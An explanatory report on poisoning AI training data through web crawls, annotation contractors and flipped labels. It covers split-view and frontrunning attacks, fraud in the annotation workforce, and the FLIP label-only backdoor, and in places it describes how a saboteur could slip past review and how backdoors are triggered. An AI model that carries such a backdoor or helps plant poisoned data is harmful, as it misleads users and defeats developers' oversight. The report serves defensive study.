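# Poisoning AI training data through crowdsourced annotation and web-scale collection

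## How training data is collected, and who can tamper with it

AI models learn from training data. Most of the training data for a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, is text that software has copied from public websites. A much smaller part is example answers, labels and ratings, some of them produced by paid workers. Data poisoning means deliberately altering training data so that a model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. Attackers have an opportunity to do this because developers take in material from an enormous number of people they have never dealt with, and nobody can read it all.

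How easily an outsider can tamper with training data depends on how the data is collected and processed, and few developers describe that process in full. Stanford CRFM, a university research centre, graded Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, on disclosure in its *Anthropic Transparency Report*. It gave the company no points for disclosing its data vendors, its data processing methods or the size of its training set. Olmo 3, a family of language models, is an exception. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, released it in late 2025 with the data and code for every stage of training, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the models were built.

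### From web page to training text

The Olmo team started with Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has been copying the web since 2007 and gives its copies away. They took 104 of its releases, running through the end of 2024, which contained 252.6 billion documents. The text at this stage comes from website owners and anyone they allow to write on their sites, such as forum members and commenters. Only the site owners check this text, and some of them don't. The developer trusts that nobody wrote a page to influence a model.

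Some companies also run their own crawlers. Anthropic states that its crawler stays away from password-protected pages and obeys robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner specifies where crawlers may go. Following these rules respects the owner's wishes but doesn't prevent the crawler from collecting deceptive content.

A saved web page is mostly code, so the next program strips out the markup and menus and keeps the readable text. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated this step and found that most reader comments come through, but the content of automatically placed adverts does not. An attacker could therefore get text through this step by posting a comment, but not by buying one of these adverts.

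Filtering then removes nearly all the collected pages. The Olmo team dropped pages from blocklisted addresses, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, common spam phrases, and text in languages other than English. That left 38.8 billion documents. Removing exact copies, near-copies and repeated passages cut that to 9.7 billion. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar sequence of cleaning and deduplication as standard practice.

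A small program called a classifier then gave each remaining page a quality score. The team had trained it to distinguish question-and-answer and chat text they considered good from a sample of ordinary web text. They sorted the pages by topic and score, discarded the low-scoring ones and repeated the best up to seven times.

These steps improve the model and make it cheaper to train. They also hinder crude attacks, because pasting one document onto ten thousand sites gains little if deduplication leaves a single copy. But none of the steps checks whether a statement is true. A fluent, false article on a site with no history of spam has few of the features the rules screen for. If it scored well, the repetition step would include it in the training data several times.

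The finished mixture held 5.93 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Common Crawl supplied 76% of them, in 3.15 billion documents. Wikipedia and Wikibooks supplied 0.04%, from a March 2023 copy almost two years older than the newest web pages in the set. A person reading one Common Crawl document every minute, without sleeping, would need about 6,000 years to finish.

Other developers start from other datasets, but these are not fully independent. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), a project on language models small enough to run on personal devices, combined the Olmo web data with two other collections, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu. All three derive from Common Crawl. Removing duplicates from the project's whole data pool eliminated 11.6% of the tokens, and most of the overlap was between the datasets derived from Common Crawl. A single planted page can therefore reach several developers that have never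 shared data with each other.

The model then goes through pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token across the whole mixture. For the larger Olmo 3 model, pretraining and the two shorter stages that followed took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors. If someone discovers poisoned data afterwards, the developer's only sure remedy may be to retrain the model from scratch.

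Midtraining, one of the shorter stages, used 100 billion tokens of more carefully chosen material, but it is harder to tell who supplied what. Nearly 6% of it began as Reddit threads on academic subjects. A commercial language model rewrote these as multiple-choice questions, but the facts still come from whoever posted in the threads. The Olmo team judged such sources by whether adding them raised scores on standard tests, which is a reasonable way to catch material that makes a model worse in general but a poor way to catch a single planted claim.

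### Examples and ratings from people

Fine-tuning is later training on a smaller, chosen set of data that shapes how the model responds. People have long supplied such deliberately chosen data. More than 49,000 online workers labelled the first 3.2 million pictures in ImageNet, the dataset from which much of modern image recognition developed. For a chatbot, the equivalent of a labelled picture is a prompt paired with a good answer, or a judgement about which of two answers is better.

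The smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model learned from 2.27 million such examples, with prompts from 16 collections. One collection, which supplied about 83,000, records real people's conversations with a chatbot. Other language models wrote much of the reasoning and many of the answers. So the Olmo team mostly trusted the compilers of earlier collections and the models that produced the text, and relied on automated filters to remove unsuitable text.

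Anthropic's process depends more visibly on people. According to Anthropic, the model produces several responses to a prompt, and human reviewers then assess them for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. Records of which of two answers reviewers prefer are called preference data, and training on them moves the model towards the kind of answer reviewers favour. The developer sees the ratings but has to guess the reasons for them. Stanford CRFM lists labelling services, paid contractors and users who have opted in among the company's suppliers, but found no public account of the instructions the workers receive. Where an outside firm recruits the workers, the developer has to rely at least partly on that firm to know who they are.

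*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) distinguishes sharply between pretraining, which an outsider can reach by putting content on the web, and later stages, where attacks assume access to some part of the pipeline that an ordinary web user does not have. This distinction seems too sharp, since anyone can apply for annotation work and some companies train on feedback that users submit. Still, an attacker has to get past a recruiter or open an account, which is more than a web page requires. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, add that example answers and preference data often come from different sources, so two attackers unaware of each other could each poison one.

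### Why datasets circulate as address lists or snapshots

Developers often use datasets that a third party has assembled from the web. When a dataset has billions of items, distributing the files themselves is awkward. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of LAION-5B, which has five billion captioned images and takes up several hundred terabytes. Storing and serving that much data is expensive, and the images may belong to someone else or show people who never agreed to appear.

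LAION-5B is a distributed dataset, published as a list of web addresses for pictures, each with a caption. Users download the pictures from the original sites, perhaps years later. The pictures can change in that time even though the list stays the same, so whoever controls an address on the day of the download decides what the user gets. Exploiting this gap is called split-view poisoning.

Wikipedia and Common Crawl publish snapshots, which are copies of a changing source taken at a particular time and not updated afterward. A snapshot spares websites from thousands of separate crawls and gives everyone who downloads it the same data, but it also preserves any errors present when it was taken. Wikipedia's volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, but a malicious edit that is live when the software copies the page stays in that snapshot permanently. Timing an edit to achieve this is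 called frontrunning poisoning.

Both arrangements rely on an assumption that nobody checks by default. Users of an address list assume that each picture is still the one the list's maintainer saw, while users of a snapshot assume that moderators had found any problems before it was taken.

### What counts as poisoning

Bad training data is common, and most of it is accidental. A tired worker and a saboteur can enter the same wrong label, but their intent differs. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) therefore distinguishes passive contamination from active poisoning. Intent matters in practice because an attacker can choose which items to corrupt. Carlini and colleagues note that large models tolerate a good deal of random label error, but a tiny amount of deliberately chosen error can be enough to produce a particular mistake.

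Poisoning also differs from evasion, in which an attacker alters the input to a finished model but not the model itself. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US standards agency's guide to such attacks, mentions altered images of stop signs that software mistook for speed limit signs. The attacker has to repeat evasion for each new input, whereas poisoning puts the fault in the model itself, so it reaches everyone who uses that model.

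Poisoning is most easily confused with a chatbot reading a false web page while it answers a question, which doesn't change the model. If the page also contains hidden instructions to the chatbot, the attack is an indirect prompt injection, which Vassilev and colleagues class separately from poisoning. Anthropic uses one bot to gather pages for developing models and others to search the web or fetch pages for a user. A single false page could both corrupt training data and mislead a chatbot that looks it up. Taking the page down ends its effect on live answers, provided no stored copy is in use, but doesn't fix a model that has already trained on it.

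Some poisoning attacks plant a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a signal chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. A model might answer normally until a certain phrase appears in the prompt, then produce gibberish or comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Ordinary testing can miss a backdoor because the testers do not know the trigger.

### What attackers control and what they want

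An attacker rarely controls everything about a training example. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, sort attacks by the part that the attacker changes:

- **The label alone.** A dishonest annotator who receives a photograph and has to say what it shows is in this position. So is someone who rates two answers that a model has written.
- **The content alone.** The new owner of an address in an image dataset can replace the picture, but the caption stays as the maintainer recorded it. Attackers in this position need content that does its damage under a label they did not choose.
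- **Both.** Most backdoor attacks fall here, because the attacker wants to tie a trigger to a behaviour. A contractor who writes prompts and answers controls both.

Pretraining text does not quite fit this scheme. It has no separate label, because the model learns to predict each word from the words before it, so whoever writes a page in effect also writes its labels.

Attackers also differ in how long they control the data. Someone who owns a web address can change its content at any time and does not need to know when a developer will next download it. An edit to a closely watched encyclopedia article may last only minutes, so the editor needs either luck or knowledge of the download schedule. An annotator's control lasts as long as the account does, but usually covers only the items that the platform assigns. Even lasting control over a page does not guarantee that its content will enter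 the training set. Graf and colleagues point out that site owners, crawler operators and developers each control a step in the process, so an outsider can usually give only an inclusion probability, the chance that planted content ends up in the final set.

The crudest attacks are meant to make a model worse at everything, and developers are most likely to notice these because the damage shows up in routine tests. A targeted attack is meant to cause one mistake, such as giving the wrong name for one person's face, while leaving the rest of the model's behaviour intact. A backdoor's effect stays hidden until someone supplies the trigger.

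Zhao and colleagues cover only those three goals, but language models also make swaying users' opinions an attractive goal. Graf and colleagues describe attackers who treat a future model as a way to reach its users, and they test planted text that favours one company over its competitor. Such an attack has no trigger to find, and no single answer has to be plainly wrong. A developer who noticed the bias might well attribute it to opinions that are common on the web.

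The amount of poison in a dataset can be measured as a poisoning rate, which is the share of the training data that the attacker controls, or as the number of poisoned items. The choice of measure affects how worrying the threat appears. If an attacker plants 250 documents, the poisoning rate is 0.025% in a dataset of a million documents and 0.000025% in a dataset of a billion.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor at every model size they tried. This suggests that, at least for attacks of this kind, the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the dataset. If attackers needed a fixed share, such as the 0.1% assumed in earlier experiments, they would have to plant a million documents among a billion, so larger datasets would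 be harder to poison. If they need only a fixed number, a larger dataset gives no such protection and makes human checking even less realistic.

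## Getting into an annotation workforce

Annotators, the people who label, rate or write training examples, are now hired mostly online and through outside companies. Large numbers of workers who never intended to do the job honestly appear to have been hired this way. Nearly all the known cases were motivated by money. It is harder to tell whether someone who wanted to damage a model could get in the same way, and these fraud cases are only partial evidence.

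### How developers buy annotation work

Large developers buy much of their annotation from intermediaries. One of the biggest, Mercor, began by matching overseas engineers with technology firms and now sells training data. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng), in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), reports that by Mercor's count about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, and that its customers have included OpenAI and Anthropic. The sociologist Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, quotes a Guardian report that Google hired raters through GlobalLogic and Accenture, and earlier through Appen. Uber entered the business more recently, and Bitter (2026), in *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours*, interviewed four people who had trained AI through Uber.

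凤凰网 describes the recruitment of a former journalist, identified by the pseudonym Katya. She clicked on a LinkedIn advert from the recruiter Crossing Hurdles, which took her to Mercor's site and an interview with an AI. She suspected a scam and closed the page, but applied some weeks later after receiving a message inviting her to. Mercor then emailed her an offer of work, on condition that she sign a contract, accept a background check and install monitoring software.

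She joined several hundred people writing questions users might ask a chatbot, ideal answers, and detailed criteria for judging an answer. Her managers referred to the company whose model they were training only as "the client". Mercor cancelled the project within days. It soon offered her another, with an online briefing 45 minutes after she signed.

A developer at the far end of this chain can inspect the finished data but sees little of how people produced it. The intermediary knows how many applicants it turned away, which qualifications it checked and how much bad work it threw out, but the developer learns only what the intermediary chooses to report. A separate recruiter puts the developer another step away from the workers. Crossing Hurdles also found workers for Project Lily, in which contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and score the replies, according to International Business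 Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026). OpenAI may never have dealt with the firm that first selected them.

When workers sign up remotely, even the intermediary can't be certain who is at the keyboard. Some intermediaries try to compensate by monitoring the computer. *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps* (Down, 2026) reports that Outlier, a platform owned by the annotation company Scale AI, monitors workers through screenshots. But a screenshot of careful work doesn't show who is doing it.

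Secrecy about clients also prevents workers from warning developers about colleagues who cheat. Workers who don't know whose model they are training can report the cheating only to the intermediary, which has a commercial reason to keep such problems quiet. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, based on a survey of 160 US data workers and 15 interviews, describes complex webs of contractors and restrictive nondisclosure agreements that make people afraid to speak up.

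### The trade in verified accounts

Annotation work can also pass to someone neither the developer nor the intermediary agreed to. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* investigates Facebook groups where people buy, sell and rent accounts on annotation platforms, most often Outlier. The trade exists because Outlier bases pay on what is customary in each country, so someone in Kenya or India can earn more through an account registered in Europe or North America. The account's owner takes a cut without doing any of the work. One Kenyan worker said the owner of a Canadian account let him keep half of the earnings.

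The reporters ran two undercover tests. In the first, they posed as a Spanish resident. A man with a Kenyan phone number wanted to open an Outlier account using the Spaniard's phone number and personal details. Outlier sent a text message to the phone and then requested photo identification, and the reporters stopped there. In the second, they tried to buy an account that was already set up. They paid $100 in two instalments, and the seller demanded another $50, but they never received the account.

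For the second test, they posed as a Romanian account owner and advertised for someone to do the work for 40% of the earnings. Six people in Kenya expressed interest, and a seventh person, in India, offered to sell an Indian account for $25. Two of the Kenyans shared images of the Canadian and Italian accounts they said they had been using. Another, who described himself as a coordinator with a team of workers, complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts for fraud and that he couldn't work out how it had detected them.

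Neither test got an impostor into a working account, so the evidence that the trade delivers what it advertises comes from people with something to sell. The coordinator's complaint seems more believable than the rest because it made him look like a worse business partner. If it is true, one person had dozens of accounts running before Outlier caught them.

AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be sure that the people who sign up are the people who do the tasks. A spokesperson didn't answer directly, but said that every contributor must pass identity verification before getting work, and that the company monitors behaviour and deactivates accounts it finds suspicious. Verification at sign-up would do little to stop an account owner who passes it honestly and then gives someone else the password.

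### Spam in Scale AI's work for Google

An earlier case suggests how much bad data can get in when an intermediary has to grow quickly. Inc. magazine obtained internal Scale AI documents, covering March 2023 to April 2024, about "Bulba Experts", a programme to train Google's AI. According to Landymore's summary of Inc.'s findings in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, Scale was supposed to staff the programme with specialists, but contributors flooded it with what the documents called spam, including gibberish, false information and reasoning copied from a chatbot.

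A former manager who approved contributors' work told Inc. that nobody ran background checks or verified the degrees that clients required. The same manager recalled that another team once sent over 800 spammers, who then spammed every task. Former contractors said that many spammers got paid anyway, and that some whom Scale had removed came back by disguising their location. Scale responded in part by rejecting or removing contributors from whole countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela, which must have cost honest workers their jobs too. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) describes company files, left open to anyone with the link, that marked some workers as "cheating" and named others whom Scale had banned by mistake.

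Scale's spokesperson told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies, and that the documents showed safeguards for removing spam before any data went to customers. This reply doesn't rule out that spam entered the programme. The disagreement is about whether it reached Google, which Inc. doesn't seem to have established. In a passage quoted in ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025), Inc. only asks whether workers without the right credentials had contaminated Google's data.

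### Annotators who use AI

By September 2026, letting a chatbot do the work may have been the most common reason for dismissing OpenAI's contractors. One contractor told the journalist Joseph Cox that "it's pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP". *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors, on projects that can involve more than ten thousand people. Two of the three said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One contractor, who admitted using it, shared what appeared to be a termination letter about the "authenticity" of their work. Two of the three worked for Mercor, which said its contracts forbid using language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one. OpenAI declined to comment, according to Slashdot's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired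 For Using AI To Train the AI* (2026).

The people who check this work are also contractors, and their instructions forbid them to use AI detection software because it is unreliable. They look for repetitive wording, heavy use of dashes and suspiciously fast work. Scale had instead advised supervisors on the Google programme to run submissions through a detector. The newer rule is probably better, but it relies heavily on the reviewer's judgment, and someone who rewrites the chatbot's answer and waits a while before submitting it has a good chance of avoiding detection. The dismissals are therefore weak evidence of how many people use AI without getting caught.

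Within months of ChatGPT's release, researchers were measuring how often crowd workers used it. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, to shorten summaries of medical research. They had trained a classifier to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries from ones that people had written for an earlier study. It labelled between 33% and 46% of the new summaries as AI-written, depending on the confidence threshold. With only 46 summaries, the true share could easily have been a quarter or a half.

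A month later the same researchers tried the task on Prolific, a platform aimed at academic studies. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, estimated that about a third of 168 workers had used AI. In a follow-up with 720 workers, they asked some not to use AI and showed them the source text as an image, which was harder to copy into a chatbot. Estimated use fell from 27.6% to 15.9%.

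Two years later, suspected AI use differed greatly between platforms. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey about drones in the summer of 2025 and looked for signs of AI use, such as pasted text. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk. They couldn't confirm which answers were AI-written, and a short opinion survey differs too much from a summarising task for the figures to show a trend. Everyone in the study had an approval rating above 98%, so a good record evidently doesn't mean that a worker writes their own answers.

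None of these studies covers contracted annotation of the kind Mercor sells, where people earn more and have more to lose, so they don't give a rate for it. They do suggest that buyers often fail to notice AI-generated answers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from online workers. Only 44 of those 100 had seen AI-generated answers. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which may mean that less experienced researchers were missing them.

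### Four kinds of worker

A single wrong label looks the same whether the worker who entered it was careless, dishonest, using AI or malicious. A worker's errors taken together can be more informative, because these kinds of workers want different things.

Careless workers just want to get through the day, and they tend to make more mistakes when tasks are long, dull or rushed. Some only seem careless because they lack training or time. In the survey by Communications Workers of America, 87% of respondents said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training, and of those who had a set time per task, more than half felt it was often too short for accurate work. Errors from inattention are random, but a confusing instruction can produce consistent errors because many people misread it in the same way.

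Workers who cheat for pay want the most money for the least effort. They choose the same option over and over, enter nonsense or paste text from elsewhere, so their answers have little to do with the item. They have a reason to pass any test that affects their pay, so they may do well on questions they recognise as checks. If one person works through several accounts, the same habits are likely to show up in all of them.

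Workers who use AI often have the same motive, but their output looks much better. In the Prolific study by Veselovsky and colleagues, summaries that the classifier labelled as AI-written kept 40.1% of the important keywords, against 31.2% for the human ones. They were also more alike, scoring 45.6% against 27.1% on a measure of similarity. When the chatbot makes a mistake, several workers who consulted it will probably submit the same one, and their agreement will look like confirmation. The data may also reflect the chatbot's preferences when the developer was paying to learn people's preferences. The researchers warn against treating all AI use as cheating, since help with wording may be harmless in some tasks.

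A malicious worker trying to change what the model does would do best to answer honestly almost all the time and answer wrongly only on one subject, such as a particular company's products. The worker's overall accuracy would be excellent, and the few errors would all lean the same way. A saboteur who picked the worst answer every time would disagree with everyone else and soon stand out.

In practice the four kinds overlap. A spammer who pastes in a chatbot's answers is both cheating for pay and using AI, and a saboteur who answers at random produces much the same answers as an inattentive worker.

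### From fraud to sabotage

A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for various companies, told Cox that they sometimes deliberately chose the worst response to sabotage the training, and at other times chose at random. The contractor doubted that this made much difference because hundreds of other people were rating too, according to the rest of the quotation, which Slashdot reproduces. This is one anonymous person's account, and their aim seems to have been to make AI worse in general.

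A limited search found no confirmed case of annotators poisoning training data for a political or commercial purpose. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because nondisclosure agreements would keep most incidents out of the press and the developer might not recognise an incident.

There is no confirmed case of saboteurs joining an annotation workforce, so the concern rests on an inference from fraud that if spammers can get in, saboteurs can too. The inference is fairly strong for one person who wants to do general damage. It is much weaker for a group that wants to plant a specific belief in a specific company's model, because the group faces several obstacles that a spammer can ignore.

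Entry is the easiest step. The Dutch journalist van Bergeijk (2025) worked undercover as a trainer for Outlier after a recruiter approached him, as he describes in *Heeaal leuke mensen! Haha!*. A qualified person with a hidden purpose can simply apply, and needs false accounts only to pose as several people at once. Organised groups can also get hired under false identities, at least in other lines of work. The Hacker News' *North Korean Job Fraud Expands Beyond IT Into Healthcare and Sales* (2026) describes North Korean workers who win remote jobs this way. Their motive is money, and they send their salaries back to the regime, according to Collins (2026) in *North Korea accounts for almost half of all attacks against tech industry*. These reports don't show that the workers have tried annotation, but they do show that a state can keep up this kind of deception across many employers.

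Getting the right task is harder. A spammer will take anything that pays, but an attacker with a specific target has to wait for relevant work. Katya didn't know whose model she was training and couldn't choose when one project ended and the next began. Client secrecy, which hides so much from developers, gives them some protection here, but it isn't reliable. The open Scale AI files that Ticong describes included at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google's chatbot, and some files still had Google's branding. Outsiders could edit some of the files. If those included instructions, an outsider could have misdirected honest workers without joining the workforce, though there is no report that anyone did. Workers who write their own prompts and answers, as Katya did, also have some freedom to choose the subject.

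The comparison with fraud is least helpful on coordination, because spammers do not need to agree with one another. Suppose that a saboteur controlled 40 accounts, the number the coordinator said he had lost, in a project with 10,000 raters. If three raters chosen at random judged each item and the majority won, the saboteur would hold two of the three votes on about one item in 21,000. The saboteur's odds improve in a small pool of specialists, or where a few people run many of the accounts. Xu and Malkin found that 40.8% of their MTurk participants had closely related network addresses, which at least suggests the latter, although people can share a network for innocent reasons. Voting also offers no protection when each example has a single author, because one account is then enough to submit a poisoned answer and only a reviewer could stop it.

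A saboteur may survive that review more easily than a spammer. Spammers submit bad work and depend on reviewers being too busy to catch it. A saboteur can submit good work nearly all the time, and a Kenyan worker told AlgorithmWatch that poor work got accounts suspended. OpenAI's reviewers watch for signs of AI writing, which somebody typing their own answers has no reason to show. A reviewer who knows the subject should still catch a plainly false statement. Sabotage is most likely to get past review in matters of judgement, such as which of two acceptable answers is better, because the reviewer has no clear error to correct and can mistake a steady lean towards one side for taste.

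## Mislabelling: when wrong labels average out and when they do not

Whether wrong labels harm a model depends at least as much on which items have them as on how many there are.

Label noise means wrong labels, whether accidental or deliberate. Suppose annotators are sorting product reviews into positive and negative. If they sometimes click the wrong button, every review has the same chance of a wrong label, and the noise is random. If a software fault saves some positive labels as negative, the noise is class-dependent, because the chance of an error depends only on the review's true class. If the chance depends on the review itself, the noise is content-dependent. Honest annotators produce this kind because sarcastic reviews confuse more people than plain ones. An attacker who flips labels only on reviews of one brand also produces it.

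### How flipped labels change a model's decisions

Call positive reviews class 1 and negative reviews class 0. For each review, let η be the true probability that it belongs to class 1, which can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 because some reviews are ambiguous. Let a be the chance that an annotator records a true 1 as a 0, and b the chance of the reverse.

A review can end up with the label 1 in two ways. Either it belongs to class 1 and the annotator gets it right, which has probability (1 − a)η, or it belongs to class 0 and the annotator gets it wrong, which has probability b(1 − η). Adding these gives:

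recorded probability of class 1 = (1 − a)η + b(1 − η) = (1 − a − b)η + b

*Error-Bounded Correction of Noisy Labels* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2020) uses this formula for class-dependent noise. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves that it also holds when a and b differ from item to item. A model trained on enough of these labels learns the recorded probability instead of η, and normally predicts "positive" when that probability is above 0.5.

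With random noise, a and b are equal, so the recorded probability is (1 − 2a)η + a. If a is below one half, this rises with η and equals 0.5 when η does, so it is above 0.5 for the same reviews as η is. The model therefore becomes less confident but makes the same decisions. For example, if 20% of labels are wrong, a review with η = 0.9 has a recorded probability of 0.74, and one with η = 0.6 has 0.56.

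When the noise is random, a developer can also still pick the best of several models. A model that misclassifies 5% of reviews will disagree with 23% of these noisy labels, and one that misclassifies 10% will disagree with 26%. Both appear much less accurate than they are, but the better model still has fewer apparent errors. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains that this is why choosing the model with the fewest apparent errors still works, given enough data.

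Class-dependent noise does change decisions. Suppose a = 0.3 and b = 0, so that annotators record 30% of positive reviews as negative and make no other mistakes. The recorded probability is then 0.7η, which is above 0.5 only when η is above 0.71. The model still classifies clearly positive reviews correctly, but it labels every review with η between 0.5 and 0.71 as negative. More data with the same noise won't correct these errors. This is systematic bias, meaning error that tends to go in one direction on certain content.

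A developer who knows the flip rates can correct for them. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), a paper on classifying particles, points out that class-dependent noise leaves the ranking of items intact, so the developer only has to find the right cut-off. In the example, the cut-off on the recorded probability should be 0.35 instead of 0.5. The method in *Classification with unknown class-conditional label noise on non-compact feature spaces* (2019) estimates the flip rates from the noisy data itself, using the most extreme recorded probabilities. If some reviews are certainly positive, the highest recorded probability will be 1 − a, or 0.7 here, so a is 0.3. But this relies on the same two flip rates applying to every item, and an attacker has no reason to keep them the same.

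These results also assume that the developer has enough data. If a fraction a of labels is wrong at random, the gap between the two classes shrinks to 1 − 2a of its original size, and the number of labels needed to detect it grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2a)². With 40% of labels wrong, the developer needs about 25 times as many labels as with none wrong.

The model must also be flexible enough to learn the recorded probabilities. Menon and colleagues cite an earlier proof that even random noise can reduce some simple classifiers to little better than guessing. Too much flexibility also causes problems when data are limited, because a neural network can memorise individual wrong labels.

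Finally, random noise is harmless only if the intended cut-off is 50%. Suppose a filter should remove any post with more than a 10% chance of being abusive. If 20% of labels are flipped at random, every post has at least a 20% chance of being labelled abusive, so a filter trained on those labels would remove everything until the developer raised the cut-off.

### When the errors fall on one small group

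Content-dependent noise can also be harmless. Menon and colleagues prove that the best decisions stay the same if each item's chance of a flipped label is equal in both directions and below one half. Their guarantee weakens as the highest chance for any item approaches one half. If that chance is 40%, a model's excess error on the true labels (its error beyond that of the best possible model) can be up to five times its excess error on the recorded labels.

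An attacker can break these conditions by concentrating the flips. For example, if 500 of 100,000 reviews clearly praise one brand, the attacker might relabel 300 of those 500 as negative. Within this group a is 0.6, so the recorded probability of "positive" is 0.4. A model that can recognise the brand will classify all such reviews as negative. The attacker has changed only 0.3% of the labels. If the model would otherwise have classified 95% of all reviews correctly, including these 500, its accuracy falls only to 94.5%. If the attacker had scattered the same 300 flips at random, one or two would have landed in the group and the model's decisions would have stayed the same.

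A developer might not notice even that half-point drop. Developers often test a model on labelled data they set aside, which would contain the same errors. On reviews praising the brand, the poisoned model would match 60% of the test labels and a correct model only 40%, so the poisoned model would score higher. A rater who picks the worse of two chatbot answers only when a particular company comes up creates the same kind of noise.

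In this idealised example, the model's decisions about the group stay the same until the attacker flips half of the group's labels, and then they all change at once. Real models change more gradually, and flipped labels in one group can also affect decisions about similar items. The number of flips needed still depends mainly on the size of the group, which may be tiny even when the dataset is huge.

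### Tolerance of random noise

This partly supports the view that poisoned labels are a minor worry, because large models trained on plenty of data tolerate a lot of noise. The argument is even stronger when there are many classes. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) includes a proof that noise leaves the best classifier unchanged if the most likely class stays the same for every input. Suppose a picture clearly shows a cat, and annotators who mislabel it are equally likely to choose any of nine other animals. "Cat" remains the most common label until 90% of the labels are wrong. If every mistaken annotator chooses "dog", the limit is 50%.

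Random labelling errors generally average out, but deliberately chosen ones need not. Diochnos gives an example in which a fairly small number of deliberate changes causes the usual learning procedure to produce a very bad model. Making the model larger may not help, because a more flexible model is better at distinguishing a small group from the rest of the data and may therefore reproduce that group's wrong labels more closely.

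Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa to judge whether film reviews were positive. They flipped the labels of the most influential training examples, and accuracy fell substantially as they flipped more. Their proposed defence, which trains a model against a simulated attacker who keeps flipping influential labels, preserved more of the accuracy. RoBERTa dates from 2019 and is very small by current standards, so these results are only indirect evidence about the largest models.

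### Planting a backdoor by changing only labels

An annotator who controls only labels can plant a backdoor, even though they can't put a trigger into the training images. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) showed this in *Label Poisoning is All You Need* with an attack called FLIP.

The attacker first trains a private model on images that contain the trigger, saving copies during training. A program then searches for labels on the unaltered images that would take a new model through nearly the same changes as it trains. The attacker keeps the label changes that contribute most to this effect. The developer who later trains on these labels never sees the trigger, but the resulting model responds to it.

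Jha and colleagues tested FLIP on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. The trigger was a faint wave pattern. Flipping 1,000 labels, or 2%, made the model put 99.4% of trucks with the pattern into the attacker's chosen class. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 92.4% to 90.7%. With only 500 labels flipped, the attack still succeeded 87.2% of the time.

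The choice of pictures was crucial. When Jha and colleagues relabelled randomly chosen trucks instead, they needed about ten times as many label flips, and ordinary accuracy dropped sharply. Choosing the pictures that most resembled the trigger worked no better than choosing at random. This is probably the clearest evidence that how well a model tolerates careless errors is a poor guide to how well it tolerates deliberately chosen ones.

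FLIP has limits, though. When the trigger was three altered pixels, flipping 1,000 labels gave a success rate of only 21.2%. The attack was also weaker when the attacker knew only part of the training set. In a harder test, the attacker designed the flips using a small model, and the developer used the labels to adapt a large pretrained one. In that test, 1,500 flips gave a success rate of 40%.

FLIP also lets the attacker relabel any picture in the dataset, which an ordinary annotator can't do. This level of access better fits a dishonest labelling company or somebody who can edit the finished label file.

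### Finding the flipped labels

Many backdoor defences train a model on the suspect data and then look inside the model for unusual examples. Dey and Islam (2026) argue in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* that this approach is poorly suited to finding flipped labels, because the model has already learned to fit them.

They tested this by running the same checks on different models' internal descriptions of the same pictures. One check counted how many of a picture's nearest neighbours had a different label. Its score was how often it rated a picture with a flipped label as more suspicious than a correctly labelled one, so guessing would score 50%. For dogs that the attack was meant to turn into cats, the check scored 54.6% on the poisoned model's descriptions. It scored 96.7% on those from DINOv2, a public image model trained without any of the labels, and 99.5% on those from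 a network of the same design as the poisoned one but trained on correct labels. So the check failed on the poisoned model because of the labels that model had learned, not because of its design.

The most effective audit compared each picture with the average DINOv2 description of its labelled class and of every other class. To stop pictures with flipped labels from distorting these averages, the audit first left out the 20% of each class furthest from a provisional average. It then deleted pictures that fitted another class much better than their labelled one, and Dey and Islam retrained the model on the rest.

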